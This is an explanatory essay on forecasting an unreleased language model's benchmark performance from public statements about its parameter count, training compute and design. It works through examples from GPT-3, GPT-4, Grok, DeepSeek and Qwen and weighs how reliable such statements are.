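# Forecasting a new language model's capabilities from public statements about its scale and design

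## The forecasting problem and the terms it uses

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a large amount of writing. Companies then train it further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Before releasing a new model, a company often says publicly how large it is, how much computing power went into it, or whether it accepts images as well as text. Forecasters can use these statements to estimate how capable the model will be, because models built with more computation and more data have tended to predict text better, by amounts that follow fairly smooth curves. If the curves continue, a few facts about how a company built a model give outsiders evidence of its performance before they can try it.

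### What the forecast is about

Each forecast considered here names an unreleased model and a benchmark, and predicts the model's score using only what was public at the time. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, is a benchmark of thousands of questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model* reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek gave its October 2026 update a score of 36.8 to 42.6 on this benchmark. Because even a finished model can have a range of scores, a careful forecast specifies the test conditions as well as the benchmark.

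Many public predictions do not name a test. On 10 November 2026 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, said that the unreleased Grok 5 "should exceed Opus 5.5", a model from xAI's rival Anthropic, within two or three months. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* pointed out that he gave no independent benchmark results to support this. He also did not say which test Grok 5 would do better on, so it is hard to say what result would prove him wrong.

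A more familiar kind of forecast gives the date when a model from any company will first reach 90% on some test. That date depends on the best of many models. The record score can only rise, and if one company's model falls short, another company's may still raise it, so extending the past trend is a reasonable start. When the forecast is about a single named model, no other model can make up for a weak result. In the same exchange, Musk said that Grok 4.8, then unreleased, was "not as good" as Opus 5.5. If he was right, anyone who had predicted Grok 4.8's score from the trend in record scores would have guessed too high.

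Forecasts also differ in who makes them and what information the forecaster has. For an inside forecast, a developer can train a series of small models with the same data and methods as the planned large one, measure how their errors fall as they grow, and extend the curve. The developer also knows its exact computing budget. An outside forecast lacks the private training runs and usually the exact budget, so it has errors from guessing the curve's inputs as well as errors from the curve itself. An executive's announcement that a coming model will beat a rival may rest on an inside forecast or on little evidence, so outsiders have to weigh it as they would other public statements.

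### The terms, with sizes

GPT-3, released in 2020, is a convenient reference point because OpenAI published its size and the amount of text it was trained on. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of its models since GPT-4, according to 虎嗅网's *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大”* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the renewed race to build very large models.

A model's total parameters are all the trained numbers, or weights, that it stores. Its active parameters are the weights it uses to process one token. A token is the unit of text, a word or part of one, that a model reads and predicts. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and all of them are active because every token passes through the whole network. Most of the largest current models instead use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released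 in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion total parameters but only 104 billion active ones, because it sends each token through 16 of its 896 experts. K3 therefore has sixteen times as many total parameters as GPT-3 but fewer active parameters.

Developers also measure training data in tokens, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion of them. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, written FLOP, in the final training run. It excludes experiments and failed attempts unless stated otherwise. GPT-3's training compute was about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

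Nearly all of that went into pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a very large dataset. Post-training then shapes the model for use, using examples and reinforcement learning (training by reward). The two stages can be months apart, and journalists do not always say which stage a company means by "finished training". Grok 4.8, for instance, had completed pretraining but was still in reinforcement learning when Musk compared it with Opus 5.5.

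Loss is the average error of a model's next-token predictions, measured in nats per token, and lower is better. A loss of 2.0 means that the model gives the actual next token a probability of about one in seven, as a geometric average. GPT-3's loss is about 2.0, according to a formula that DeepMind published in 2022. The formula is a scaling law, which is a fitted equation that gives loss, or another measure, as a function of parameters, data or compute. In DeepMind's formula, loss approaches 1.69 nats per token as scale increases but never falls below it.

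Because methods improve, a FLOP of training compute achieves more today than it did in 2020. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying training compute by a factor for better methods, so that models from different years can be compared. For example, if training a model to a given loss takes 10²⁴ FLOP but would have taken 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP with older methods, the model's effective compute is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP relative to those methods.

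Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer, including any long reasoning before the answer. It is roughly two FLOP per active parameter per token, or 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token for GPT-3. The total per answer can vary widely within one model because developers now let users choose an effort setting. In Anthropic's published Terminal-Bench 4.0 results, Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%, but IBTimes UK noted that the two models ran at different effort settings, so the gap is hard to interpret.

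Announcements often also include a model's context length and modalities. Context length is the largest number of tokens a model accepts at once, which was 2,048 for the original GPT-3. A modality is a type of input or output, such as text, images, audio or video. GPT-3 handled only text.

A back-test checks a forecasting method by fitting it on earlier or smaller models and scoring it on later or larger ones. For example, a forecaster could fit a formula to models trained with no more compute than GPT-3, then see how well it predicts the capabilities of a model trained with ten times GPT-3's compute.

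### From a statement to a probability

An outside forecast is a chain. One forecaster worked through most of it for GPT-4, a month before OpenAI released that model. In order, the steps are these:

1. A public statement goes in, and ranges for parameters, tokens, or chips and training time come out.
2. Those quantities go in, and an estimate of training compute in FLOP comes out.
3. Training compute, divided between parameters and tokens, goes into a scaling law, and an expected loss comes out.
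4. The expected loss goes into a curve fitted to earlier models, and a benchmark score comes out.
5. That raw score goes in, and a score corrected for what scale figures omit, such as better methods, post-training and inference compute, comes out.
6. The corrected score goes in together with the likely error of every step before it, and a range of scores with probabilities comes out.

For GPT-3, one can fill in the steps between scale and score after the fact. The model has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. It reached a loss of about 2.0 and scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. Some forecasters skip the loss and fit scores directly to compute.

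With an unreleased model, the problems tend to start with the first item on the list. In September 2026 the news site The Information reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors that the company was training a model with 2 trillion parameters and planned one with 8 trillion. 快科技's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026) assumed the smaller model was the upcoming DeepSeek V4.1 Pro and estimated that training it would take 50 to 60 trillion tokens and about 30,000 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, or half as many of the newer B200. The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* repeated the figures in English and attributed the calculation to mainland media.

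Of these numbers, only the parameter count can be traced to DeepSeek. The model's name is a guess, and 快科技 had asked an AI system to estimate its likely specifications. Calculating training compute from the number of chips also requires knowing how long they run and how busy they are. The 2 trillion figure is presumably the total parameter count. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, from April 2026, has 1.6 trillion total parameters, of which 49 billion, or about 3%, are active. If the new model is similarly sparse, about 60 billion of its parameters are active, and a forecaster who multiplies tokens by total rather than active parameters will overstate the training compute about thirtyfold.

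Corrections can matter as much as any earlier step in the chain. In September 2026 DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion total parameters, of which 8 billion are active when the model reads input and 16 billion when it writes output. It is far smaller than V4-Pro on all three counts, but DeepSeek reported better benchmark results for it and credited new pretraining methods and more reinforcement learning. A forecast from size alone would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. The scores are DeepSeek's own, but the company acted on them by starting to phase out V4-Pro and send its traffic to V4.1-Flash. It had another reason to switch, since a model with fewer active parameters is cheaper to run.

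### Who makes these forecasts, and what for

Safety planners want to know in advance whether a model is likely to be good at, say, breaking into computer systems, because tests and safeguards take months to prepare. Legislators writing rules that apply above some level of capability cannot measure the capability of a model that does not exist yet, so they may use training compute as a stand-in. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly thirty times GPT-3's training compute. Predicting whether an announced model will cross that threshold is part of the second step of the chain.

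An accurate guess about the next release is worth money to investors. Shares in several of DeepSeek's Chinese rivals fell sharply when it launched V4.1-Flash at a steep discount, The Straits Times reported. One of those rivals, Alibaba, provides the clearest recent example of an announced scale figure in use. On 22 September 2026 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that the company planned a model with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils sweeping strategy encompassing AI models, chips and data centres* compared this with the 2.4 trillion of its current flagship, Qwen 3.8 Max, and called the planned model two to four times larger. Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026) described parameters as a rough measure of a model's "size and capability", which treats a model's scale as a guide to what it can do.

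Alibaba's shares rose 5.1% that day, but it is unclear how much of the rise the parameter count explains, because the company unveiled a new chip at the same event. The figure is also less useful for forecasting the next model than it looks, because Alibaba said in a separate statement that Qwen 4 was in training and that the 5 to 10 trillion parameters applied to its successors, Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5. 虎嗅网 still reported the figure as the size of the "next-generation" model, which is what Alibaba calls Qwen 4. Qwen 4 was still in training, on Alibaba's own chips, when the company reported earnings on 19 November, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026).

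Executives make the same inference when they promote their models. In July 2026 Musk said that a Grok model with 2 trillion parameters was better in every respect than the existing one with 1.5 trillion, as IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026) reported. He also guessed that it might overtake Kimi K3, a larger model from another company with 2.8 trillion parameters. One sensible explanation is that parameter counts are more informative when data and methods stay much the same, but Musk gave no figures that would let an outsider check this.

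Traders can bet on such judgements in prediction markets. One market on the exchange Kalshi is on which company's model will lead the coding average of LiveBench on 31 December 2026. LiveBench is a benchmark whose operators regularly rewrite the questions so that models cannot memorise the answers. Any model can win, so the bet is not a forecast about a named one. In late August Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99, about two points ahead of OpenAI's best model. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reported bids of nearly sixty cents for Anthropic on a contract that pays a dollar if it wins, which implies a probability of nearly 60%. A panel of eight people, whom the article calls experts but does not name, gave Anthropic a median of 35.0% and OpenAI 36.7%. Seven of them noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series had no version under the Codex name, which the company uses for coding models,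 and thought such a release was the most likely thing to change the outcome. A trader who wanted to know which estimate was right would have needed a separate forecast of that model's score.

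## What statements about size and compute can mean

The first step of the forecasting chain is to turn a public statement into numbers, and a single sentence can often yield several sets of them. In 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told an online meetup that GPT-4 probably wouldn't be much larger than GPT-3 but would need significantly more computing power. The Decoder's *OpenAI: First insights into GPT-4 and the possible AI future* took the remark from an attendee's notes, since no recording exists. Going by figures that leaked later, GPT-4 has about ten times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses only 1.6 times as many for each token. Altman was therefore wrong about size if he meant total parameters but roughly right if he meant parameters used per token, and his reported words don't settle which he meant.

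### Total or active parameters

Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, wrote that GPT-4 has more than 1 trillion parameters and does not use all of them for every token. They kept the detailed figures for paying subscribers, but these soon leaked on Twitter, as The Decoder reported in *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked*. Thompson (2023), who collects facts and rumours about GPT-4, saved the leaked text. The figures remain unconfirmed.

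According to the leak, GPT-4 has 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, plus about 55 billion parameters that are used for every token. Each token passes through two of the experts. The total is 16 × 111 + 55 = 1,831 billion parameters, and the number active for each token is 2 × 111 + 55 = 277 billion. The leak gives the rounded figures, 1.8 trillion and 280 billion.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 (leak) | Ratio |
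|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 175 billion | 1.8 trillion | 10.3 |
| Active parameters | 175 billion | 280 billion | 1.6 |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 13 trillion | 43 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.15 × 10²⁵ | 69 |

Training compute is roughly proportional to active parameters times tokens, so multiplying active parameters by 1.6 and tokens by 43 multiplies compute by about 69. Using total parameters instead would give about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than six times the leaked figure.

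When a company announces a parameter count for a mixture-of-experts model without saying whether it is total or active, it usually means the total. The headline figures for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro are both totals. This convention helps less with Altman's remark, because he gave no number and was comparing GPT-4 with a model whose total and active counts are the same.

The speed at which a model must run provides another clue to how many of its parameters are active. To write one token, a server has to load every active parameter from memory. Patel and Wong set a target of about 33 tokens per second, which is enough for even the fastest readers. They calculated that a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips could not reach that speed with a trillion-parameter model that uses all its weights, and put the practical limit at around 300 billion parameters. The leaked active count for GPT-4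 is just below that, but this is weak confirmation because Patel and Wong's report was also the source of the leak. The limit is more useful for ruling out interpretations of a stated size. If a company plans to sell a model with several trillion parameters at ordinary speeds, only a fraction of them can be active.

The arithmetic in any source that gives these numbers is also worth redoing. Thompson's summary lists GPT-4 at 1.76 trillion parameters and calls this about 5.7 times GPT-3's size, but the correct ratio is 10. The 5.7 fits an earlier report of 1 trillion parameters from the news site Semafor, and Thompson probably left it unchanged when updating the count. The leaked text puts the computation for one token at about 560 trillion FLOP, which is a thousand times too high, since two FLOP for each of 280 billion active parameters comes to 0.56 trillion.

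### "Not much bigger"

After choosing between total and active parameters, a forecaster still has to estimate how large an increase "much bigger" means, which depends on what the speaker was comparing the model with. A few weeks before the meetup, Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, had told *WIRED* that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, which he said he had learned from talking to OpenAI. That would have been 570 times GPT-3's size. The Decoder reported that Altman said OpenAI was not aiming for that size. GPT-3 itself was more than a hundred times as large as its predecessor, GPT-2. Compared with these increases, someone at OpenAI might honestly have called a tenfold increase "not much larger", though I doubt many listeners would have taken the phrase to mean that.

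Altman was also describing a plan. Thompson dates the start of GPT-4's training to May 2022, months after the meetup, so OpenAI may have changed the design in between. The remark could have been accurate when he made it and still a poor guide to the finished model.

The remark became more definite as people paraphrased it. In the online discussion *GPT-3 not being trained on even one pass of its training dataset*, one participant wrote that "we know it's about the same size, from the Q&A". Another asked whether Altman had said that OpenAI was training a GPT-3 variant for much longer, or whether someone had inferred this from "a lot more compute" and "not much bigger". A news article reposted on cur.at reported Altman as saying that GPT-4 would "not be any bigger than GPT-3". That would mean at most 175 billion parameters, but the leaked figures are higher for both total and active parameters.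 A forecaster who relied on the article would have ruled out the reading of the remark that turned out to be roughly right.

Forecasters do best to turn a vague phrase into a written range, using the earliest wording available. For "probably won't be much larger", a reasonable range might be one to three times GPT-3's size, with some probability left for ten times, because the speaker said "probably" and may mean a larger multiple by "much larger" than the listener assumes. The limits are judgements, but writing them down lets other people dispute them.

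### Tokens collected or tokens processed

Token counts have a similar problem. The leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens includes repeats, because OpenAI reportedly went through its text twice and its code four times. If so, the number of distinct tokens is between 3.25 trillion (if everything were code) and 6.5 trillion (if everything were text).

By contrast, GPT-3's dataset held 499 billion tokens, according to Thompson, but OpenAI trained the model on only 300 billion. So GPT-4 processed 43 times as many tokens as GPT-3, while its collection of distinct text was only about 7 to 13 times as large. Thompson's summary gives a ratio of 32, which is an estimate of 16 trillion tokens, possibly including repeats, divided by the size of GPT-3's full dataset. To estimate training compute, a forecaster needs the number of tokens processed.

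People also confuse data with parameters. When Elon Musk announced that Grok 5 would have twice as many parameters as Grok 4, a widely shared post on X concluded that Grok 5 "was trained on double the data". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* (2025) reproduced the post without correcting it. Doubling the parameters at the same sparsity doubles the training compute if the data stays the same, and quadruples it if the data doubles too. Nobody could work out from Musk's parameter counts whether xAI had also doubled the data.

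### Which model a name refers to

Musk's statements about Grok also show how hard it can be to tell which model a number describes. At an investment conference in November 2025 he said that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters and that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were "based on a 3 trillion parameter model". In late May 2026 he said that xAI had finished training V9, a new base model with 1.5 trillion parameters. NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk Unveils Grok 4.5 Private Beta, Claims AI Rivals Claude Opus* (2026) compared V9 with "v8-small", a 0.5-trillion-parameter model that was then handling Grok's production traffic on X. On 28 June Musk wrote that Grok 4.5 was "based on our 1.5T V9 foundation model" and set its public release for 9 July, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026).

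Grok 4.5 is half the size of its predecessor, Grok 4, going by the 3 trillion parameters Musk had given for that model, but three times the size of the model that was answering users on X. A forecaster predicting Grok 4.5's improvement from its growth in parameters would have predicted a decline using the first baseline and an improvement using the second.

The statements can all be true. "Grok" is a product name, and xAI can use different models under it for different users or at different times. The label "v8-small" suggests that there was at least one larger v8, and NDTV Profit also calls the new base model "V9-Medium". Perhaps xAI tested and promoted the 3-trillion-parameter model while a smaller one handled most everyday requests. Musk's published remarks don't establish this, and he may also have counted parameters differently on different occasions.

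None of these statements gives an active parameter count. *Она точно лучше Grok 4.5 и может обойти Kimi* (2026), a Russian news report, relayed researcher Min Choi's comparison of Grok 4.5, with 1.5 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion. Choi said tasks cost about three times as much on Kimi. K3 has only 1.9 times as many total parameters, so total size alone does not explain the difference in cost. K3 might use more active parameters or write longer answers, or its price might include a larger profit margin.

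The later Grok figures rise steadily, from 2 trillion parameters in July 2026 to the 2.5 trillion that Musk gave for Grok 4.8 in September, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026). In mid-November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large* (2026) still described Grok 5 as a future model and reported that Musk had earlier promised it for the end of 2025. His figure of 6 trillion is therefore a year-old plan. It would make Grok 5 twice the size he gave for Grok 4, four times that of Grok 4.5, and 2.4 times that of Grok 4.8. xAI might also give the name Grok 5 to a model of a different size.

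A product's name may not identify the company that made the underlying model. On 30 November 2026 xAI, by then called SpaceX Super Intelligence, renamed its code editor from Cursor to Grok Build. HeadTopics' *SpaceX傘下、AIコードエディタ「Cursor」を「Grok Build」に名称変更* reported that the command-line version also supports models from Anthropic and Google. Anyone who sees a benchmark score for "Grok Build" would need to check which model produced it.

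### "Ten times the compute"

A multiple of compute is useful only if the forecaster knows the baseline and what the company is counting. On 21 September 2024 Musk wrote that Grok 3 "is training with 10X, soon 20X the compute of Grok 2". He named the baseline, which many announcements omit, but "compute" could mean the total number of operations in the training run or the computing power in use at that moment. "Soon 20X" fits the second reading well, since xAI was then adding chips to its data centre.

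If Musk meant computing power, the total training compute also depends on how long each run lasted. If Grok 3 trained for half as long as Grok 2, ten to twenty times the computing power would give only five to ten times the training compute. If it trained for twice as long, the result would be twenty to forty times. Musk's statement is consistent with all of these totals, the highest of which is eight times the lowest.

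It may also be unclear which stages of training the multiple covers. Suppose a developer spent 95 units of compute on pretraining a model and 5 on reinforcement learning, then announces that the next model has "ten times the training". If the multiple covers both stages, the new total is 1,000 units. If it covers only reinforcement learning and pretraining is unchanged, the total is 145 units (95 + 50), an increase of 45%.

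Loose use of the word "training" can also mislead a forecaster about timing. In September 2026 Musk said that Grok 4.8 would finish training that week and begin reinforcement learning. Anyone who took this to mean the model was finished would have expected a release far too soon. In November he specified the stage, saying "Training (aka pre-training) is done," as quoted in The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*.

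Sometimes the choice of which stages to count matters much less. According to the GPT-4 leak, OpenAI trained the model on 13 trillion tokens of text, then on about 2 trillion more tokens to handle images. If each token took a similar amount of compute, including the image stage would raise the training compute by about 15%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties here.

### Raw or effective compute

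The compute multiple a company states can also include gains from better methods. If a model uses ten times the raw compute of its predecessor and gets ten times as much out of each operation, its effective compute is a hundred times greater. A forecaster who takes the hundredfold figure as raw compute and then applies a separate tenfold correction for better methods counts the improvement twice and gets a thousandfold increase.

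In September 2024, Tadao Nagasaki, the head of OpenAI Japan, showed a slide with a future model called "GPT Next", and reports of his talk differed on what would increase about a hundredfold. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's lead Japan exec teases GPT Next, but what does it mean* gave a machine translation of a Japanese report in which he said that the model "will evolve nearly 100 times based on past achievements". DailyAI's *OpenAI Japan CEO talks about "GPT Next"* (2024) interpreted this as a hundred times GPT-4's processing power, but admitted that it was nearly impossible to tell what he was quantifying or what he was comparing it with. The Rundown AI (2024) instead described a hundredfold gain in performance from better architecture and more efficient learning as well as computing power.

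Using the leaked GPT-4 figures, the possible readings give very different amounts of compute. A hundred times GPT-4's raw compute is about 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If Nagasaki meant effective compute and a factor of ten came from better methods, the raw figure falls to 2.2 × 10²⁶. If his baseline was GPT-3, the result is only 3.1 × 10²⁵, or 1.4 times GPT-4's compute. He may also have been extending the previous jump, which would explain the words "based on past achievements", since Patel and Wong wrote that OpenAI wanted to scale up a hundredfold between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

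All of these may be wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI says "GPT Next" timelines shared by OpenAI officials are just placeholders* (2024) reports that OpenAI later called "GPT Next" a placeholder name and said the graph was only illustrative. The Decoder found this explanation a little naive, because OpenAI and Microsoft had shown similar timelines elsewhere that year. The figure of 100 is still not a measurement, though. A forecaster could reasonably take the slide as a sign that OpenAI expected a large improvement and leave the number out of any calculation.

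The bars on the slide are no better as evidence. They put GPT-3 and GPT-4 fairly close together and GPT Next far above both, a pattern that steady exponential growth could produce on an ordinary linear chart without any acceleration. If each model were a hundred times its predecessor, for example, the first two bars would be 0.01% and 1% of the height of the third.

### Listing the readings and carrying them forward

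A forecaster who keeps only the most likely reading of a statement will be overconfident, because the later steps then leave out the uncertainty about what the statement meant. It is better to list the possible readings, give each a probability and use all of them in the later steps. The list should start from the speaker's exact words and the date of the statement, and it needs to separate readings only where the difference would change a number used later.

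For Musk's 6 trillion parameters for Grok 5, two questions matter most. One is whether the plan still holds. The other is what share of the parameters will be active, assuming that 6 trillion is the total. Kimi K3 uses 3.7% of its parameters for each token, while the leaked figures for GPT-4 imply 15.6%. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the plan holds, and otherwise expects a model of about 3 trillion parameters, a little larger than Grok 4.8. Suppose also that the forecaster gives an 80% chance to a share like K3's, because recent large models tend to be very sparse, and 20% to a share like GPT-4's. If the two questions are independent, the probabilities multiply:

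| Reading | Probability | Active parameters | Chance of passing the benchmark mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 trillion total, 3.7% active | 40% | 223 billion | 70% |
| 6 trillion total, 15.6% active | 10% | 933 billion | 90% |
| 3 trillion total, 3.7% active | 40% | 111 billion | 50% |
| 3 trillion total, 15.6% active | 10% | 467 billion | 80% |

The last column illustrates the output of the later steps with invented numbers. The forecaster estimates compute, loss and score separately for each active count, and from these the chance that Grok 5 will pass some mark on a benchmark. Weighting each chance by the probability of its reading and adding the results gives 0.28 + 0.09 + 0.20 + 0.08, or 65%.

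A forecaster should work through each reading separately rather than average the active counts at the start. The average is 274 billion, but none of the readings describes a model of that size, and because scores do not rise linearly with parameters, the score for an average model can differ from the average of the scores. The average also hides the more than eightfold spread between the largest and smallest active counts. Each reading should stay the same throughout, so a forecaster should not assume a small active count when estimating compute and a large one when explaining the model's price.

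The table also shows which clarification would be worth looking for. The forecast would rise from 65% to 74% if xAI confirmed the 6 trillion figure, and fall to 56% if it announced 3 trillion. It would change more, rising to 85%, if the active share turned out to be like GPT-4's, though the forecaster considers that unlikely.

New evidence often makes some readings more likely without ruling out the others. Suppose xAI announced a low price for Grok 5 before releasing it, and the forecaster thought such a price three times as likely for the two possible models with 3.7% of their parameters active as for the other two. The forecaster would triple the old probabilities of the sparser two, then rescale all four to add up to 100%. Each of the sparser models would then have a probability of about 46%, and each of the others about 4%. The forecast would fall slightly, to 62%.

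## How far to trust a statement about an unreleased model

A forecaster can know exactly what a statement means and still have good reason to doubt it. When Andrew Feldman of Cerebras said that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, his meaning was much clearer than Sam Altman's when he said that the model probably wouldn't be much larger than GPT-3. Feldman's figure was also about 55 times too high, if the leaked 1.8 trillion is right. Reliability therefore needs its own assessment, and five questions cover most of it:

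- Who spoke, and what could they have known? An executive of the developer probably knows the current plan, while a supplier or a rival usually has it second-hand.
- How did the words reach the public? Notes, translations and headlines tend to drop a speaker's hedges.
- How old are they? A developer can change a design until training begins, and can add abilities even later.
- What does the speaker gain if people believe the statement? Someone raising money or selling chips has a reason to choose the largest defensible number.
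- Does anything independent agree? Ten articles that repeat one remark are still only one piece of evidence.

### The 2021 question session

Altman made his remark about GPT-4's size on 5 September 2021, at an online meetup named after the blog Astral Codex Ten. The invitation on the forum LessWrong, *Sam Altman at the AstralCodexTen Online Meetup* (JoshuaFox, 2021), invited questions on any topic and didn't mention recording or note-taking. Nobody recorded the session. The Decoder put the attendance at about 250, though *Sam Altman Q&A Notes* (p.b.) gives 250 as the limit on places.

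p.b. had been frustrated to find no record of an earlier session with Altman, so this time took notes and posted them on LessWrong. They consisted of thirty or so short points, each condensing an answer that had often lasted several minutes. According to The Decoder, Altman also said that GPT-4 would handle only text and would accept a longer context. He expected progress to come mainly from better data, better algorithms and more precise fine-tuning.

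Attendees soon disagreed about the notes. One complained that the notes often gave a flat conclusion where Altman had called the question tricky and said which way he was leaning. They argued over a note that GPT-5 might be able to pass the Turing test but that it probably wasn't worth the effort. The critic remembered Altman saying that this was feasible in the near term but would take a lot of work better spent elsewhere, so OpenAI was unlikely to try. The note-taker saw no real difference between the two versions and pointed out that the post included a warning that it wasn't verbatim and might contain errors. A third attendee thought both versions were true and that people would care about different parts of the answer.

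The critic also said that some of the notes were wrong, but hadn't taken any notes and didn't want to correct the record from memory. p.b. clarified some points after hearing from other participants, several of whom thought the notes were accurate for such a short summary. Outsiders still can't tell how confident Altman sounded about GPT-4. The notes left out the questions he was answering and, according to p.b., the start of one answer, "Oh, this is a dangerous question".

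A separate argument later began over whether p.b. should have published the notes. Some attendees understood that Altman had agreed to speak only if there was no recording or transcript. One of them first remembered an explicit request to keep the talk off the record, then conceded that probably nobody had used that phrase. LessWrong's moderators took the post down while they asked Altman. He replied that he liked to talk to the community in an "off the record-ish way", and the post stayed down. Since people who had just attended the talk couldn't agree on its ground rules, their memories of a hedge about parameter counts deserve some caution too.

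Altman could have objected to accurate notes too, so his preference is not evidence that these were wrong. The informal setting may have made him more candid. But with the post gone, forecasters had to rely on private copies or on journalists' accounts of one attendee's summary.

Another attendee noted Altman's prediction that people would stop comparing models by parameter count, just as they had stopped comparing processors by gigahertz. Altman later made the same comparison in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, so the attendees' notes seem to have captured at least his general view correctly. The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* credits the passage to Fridman, but this must be a mistake, since the speaker goes on to call OpenAI "we". Even a full transcript can evidently contain errors that matter.

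The specific remarks about GPT-4 were partly right. The leaked figures support his prediction of a large increase in compute, and GPT-4 accepted 8,192 tokens at launch, four times GPT-3's limit. But the model OpenAI released on 14 March 2023 could read images, so the remark that it would be text-only did not hold.

As with the remark about size, Altman may have described the plan accurately at the time. The Decoder's *GPT-4 reveal*, published a few days before the release, suggested that the model he had in mind in 2021 might have become GPT-3.5. Although his remark had become less reliable by then, the article made it firmer, reporting that he had said GPT-4 would "definitely" be text-based. That word doesn't appear in the outlet's own report from 2021.

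### The 100-trillion-parameter claim

Feldman made his claim while promoting a product. In August 2021 Cerebras announced that it could link 192 of its CS-2 computers to handle models with up to 120 trillion parameters. VentureBeat's *Cerebras CS-2 brain-scale chip can power AI models with 120 trillion parameters* (2021) quoted him as saying that this would make "brain-scale" networks possible, about a hundred times larger than the largest then in existence. Feldman told *WIRED*, in *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, that Cerebras had tested the system with synthetic parameters because nobody had a model that large. One analyst in the *WIRED* article doubted how large the market would be. If OpenAI were planning a model with 100 trillion parameters, that would have largely answered the analyst's doubt.

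Feldman may not have invented the number. Cerebras had talked to engineers at OpenAI, and one of them may have speculated about a distant model that Feldman mistook for GPT-4. He also said that GPT-4 wouldn't be ready for several years, which fits a distant model better than the one OpenAI released nineteen months later.

Altman contradicted the figure at the September session, and his word deserved more weight because he ran the company that would build the model. He was also an investor in Cerebras, according to *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, which gave him a small financial reason to let the claim stand. But he may have wanted to keep expectations for GPT-4 low. His denial would still have been the better guide, because a chief executive who expected to release a model of that size would have had little reason to deny it when he could have declined to answer.

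The claim spread anyway, and in The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4* a newsletter writer accepts part of the blame. Feldman had said GPT-4 "will be about" 100 trillion parameters, but the writer wrote in a September 2021 headline that it "will have" them. Feldman's "several years" became "a few years". The article reached about 100,000 views. Altman denied the claim soon afterwards, but the writer didn't publish a correction until April 2022.

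After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, graphics showing a tiny GPT-3 beside an enormous GPT-4 circulated more widely than ever, and two of them drew a combined 5 million views on Twitter. In January 2023, Altman called the figure "complete bullshit" in an interview reported by Futurism. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* noted that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had posted a parody of the graphic. By then a forecaster could have found far more posts supporting the claim than denying it, but the denials came from the people building the model.

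The graphic may have a different origin. Fridman told Altman in the March 2023 interview that it came from a talk he gave around the time of GPT-3's release, in which he compared the parameters of language models with the synapses of the human brain. He said he had mentioned GPT-4 but should have said "GPT-N", meaning some later model. A common rough estimate for the brain is 100 trillion synapses, and Cerebras was advertising its system as brain-scale. The graphic and Feldman's claim could therefore give the same number because both are based on the brain, even if nobody had learned of such a plan at OpenAI. When two sources agree on a number, it helps to check whether both could have taken it from somewhere else.

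### Estimates of rivals' models

The largest American developers now rarely disclose their models' sizes, so many of the figures in circulation come from outsiders. Elon Musk has made public claims about the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus, although Anthropic doesn't publish parameter counts. He may have heard something from engineers who changed employers, or he may be estimating from price and speed, as any outsider could. He also benefits if people think Grok performs well for its size. Unless he explains where such a figure comes from, it deserves much less weight than his statements about Grok's current models, whose size he can check. His incentives matter even when he talks about Grok. He gave the 6-trillion figure for Grok 5 at an investment conference, where he also promised, as quoted by IBTimes UK, that it would be "the smartest AI in the world by a significant margin".

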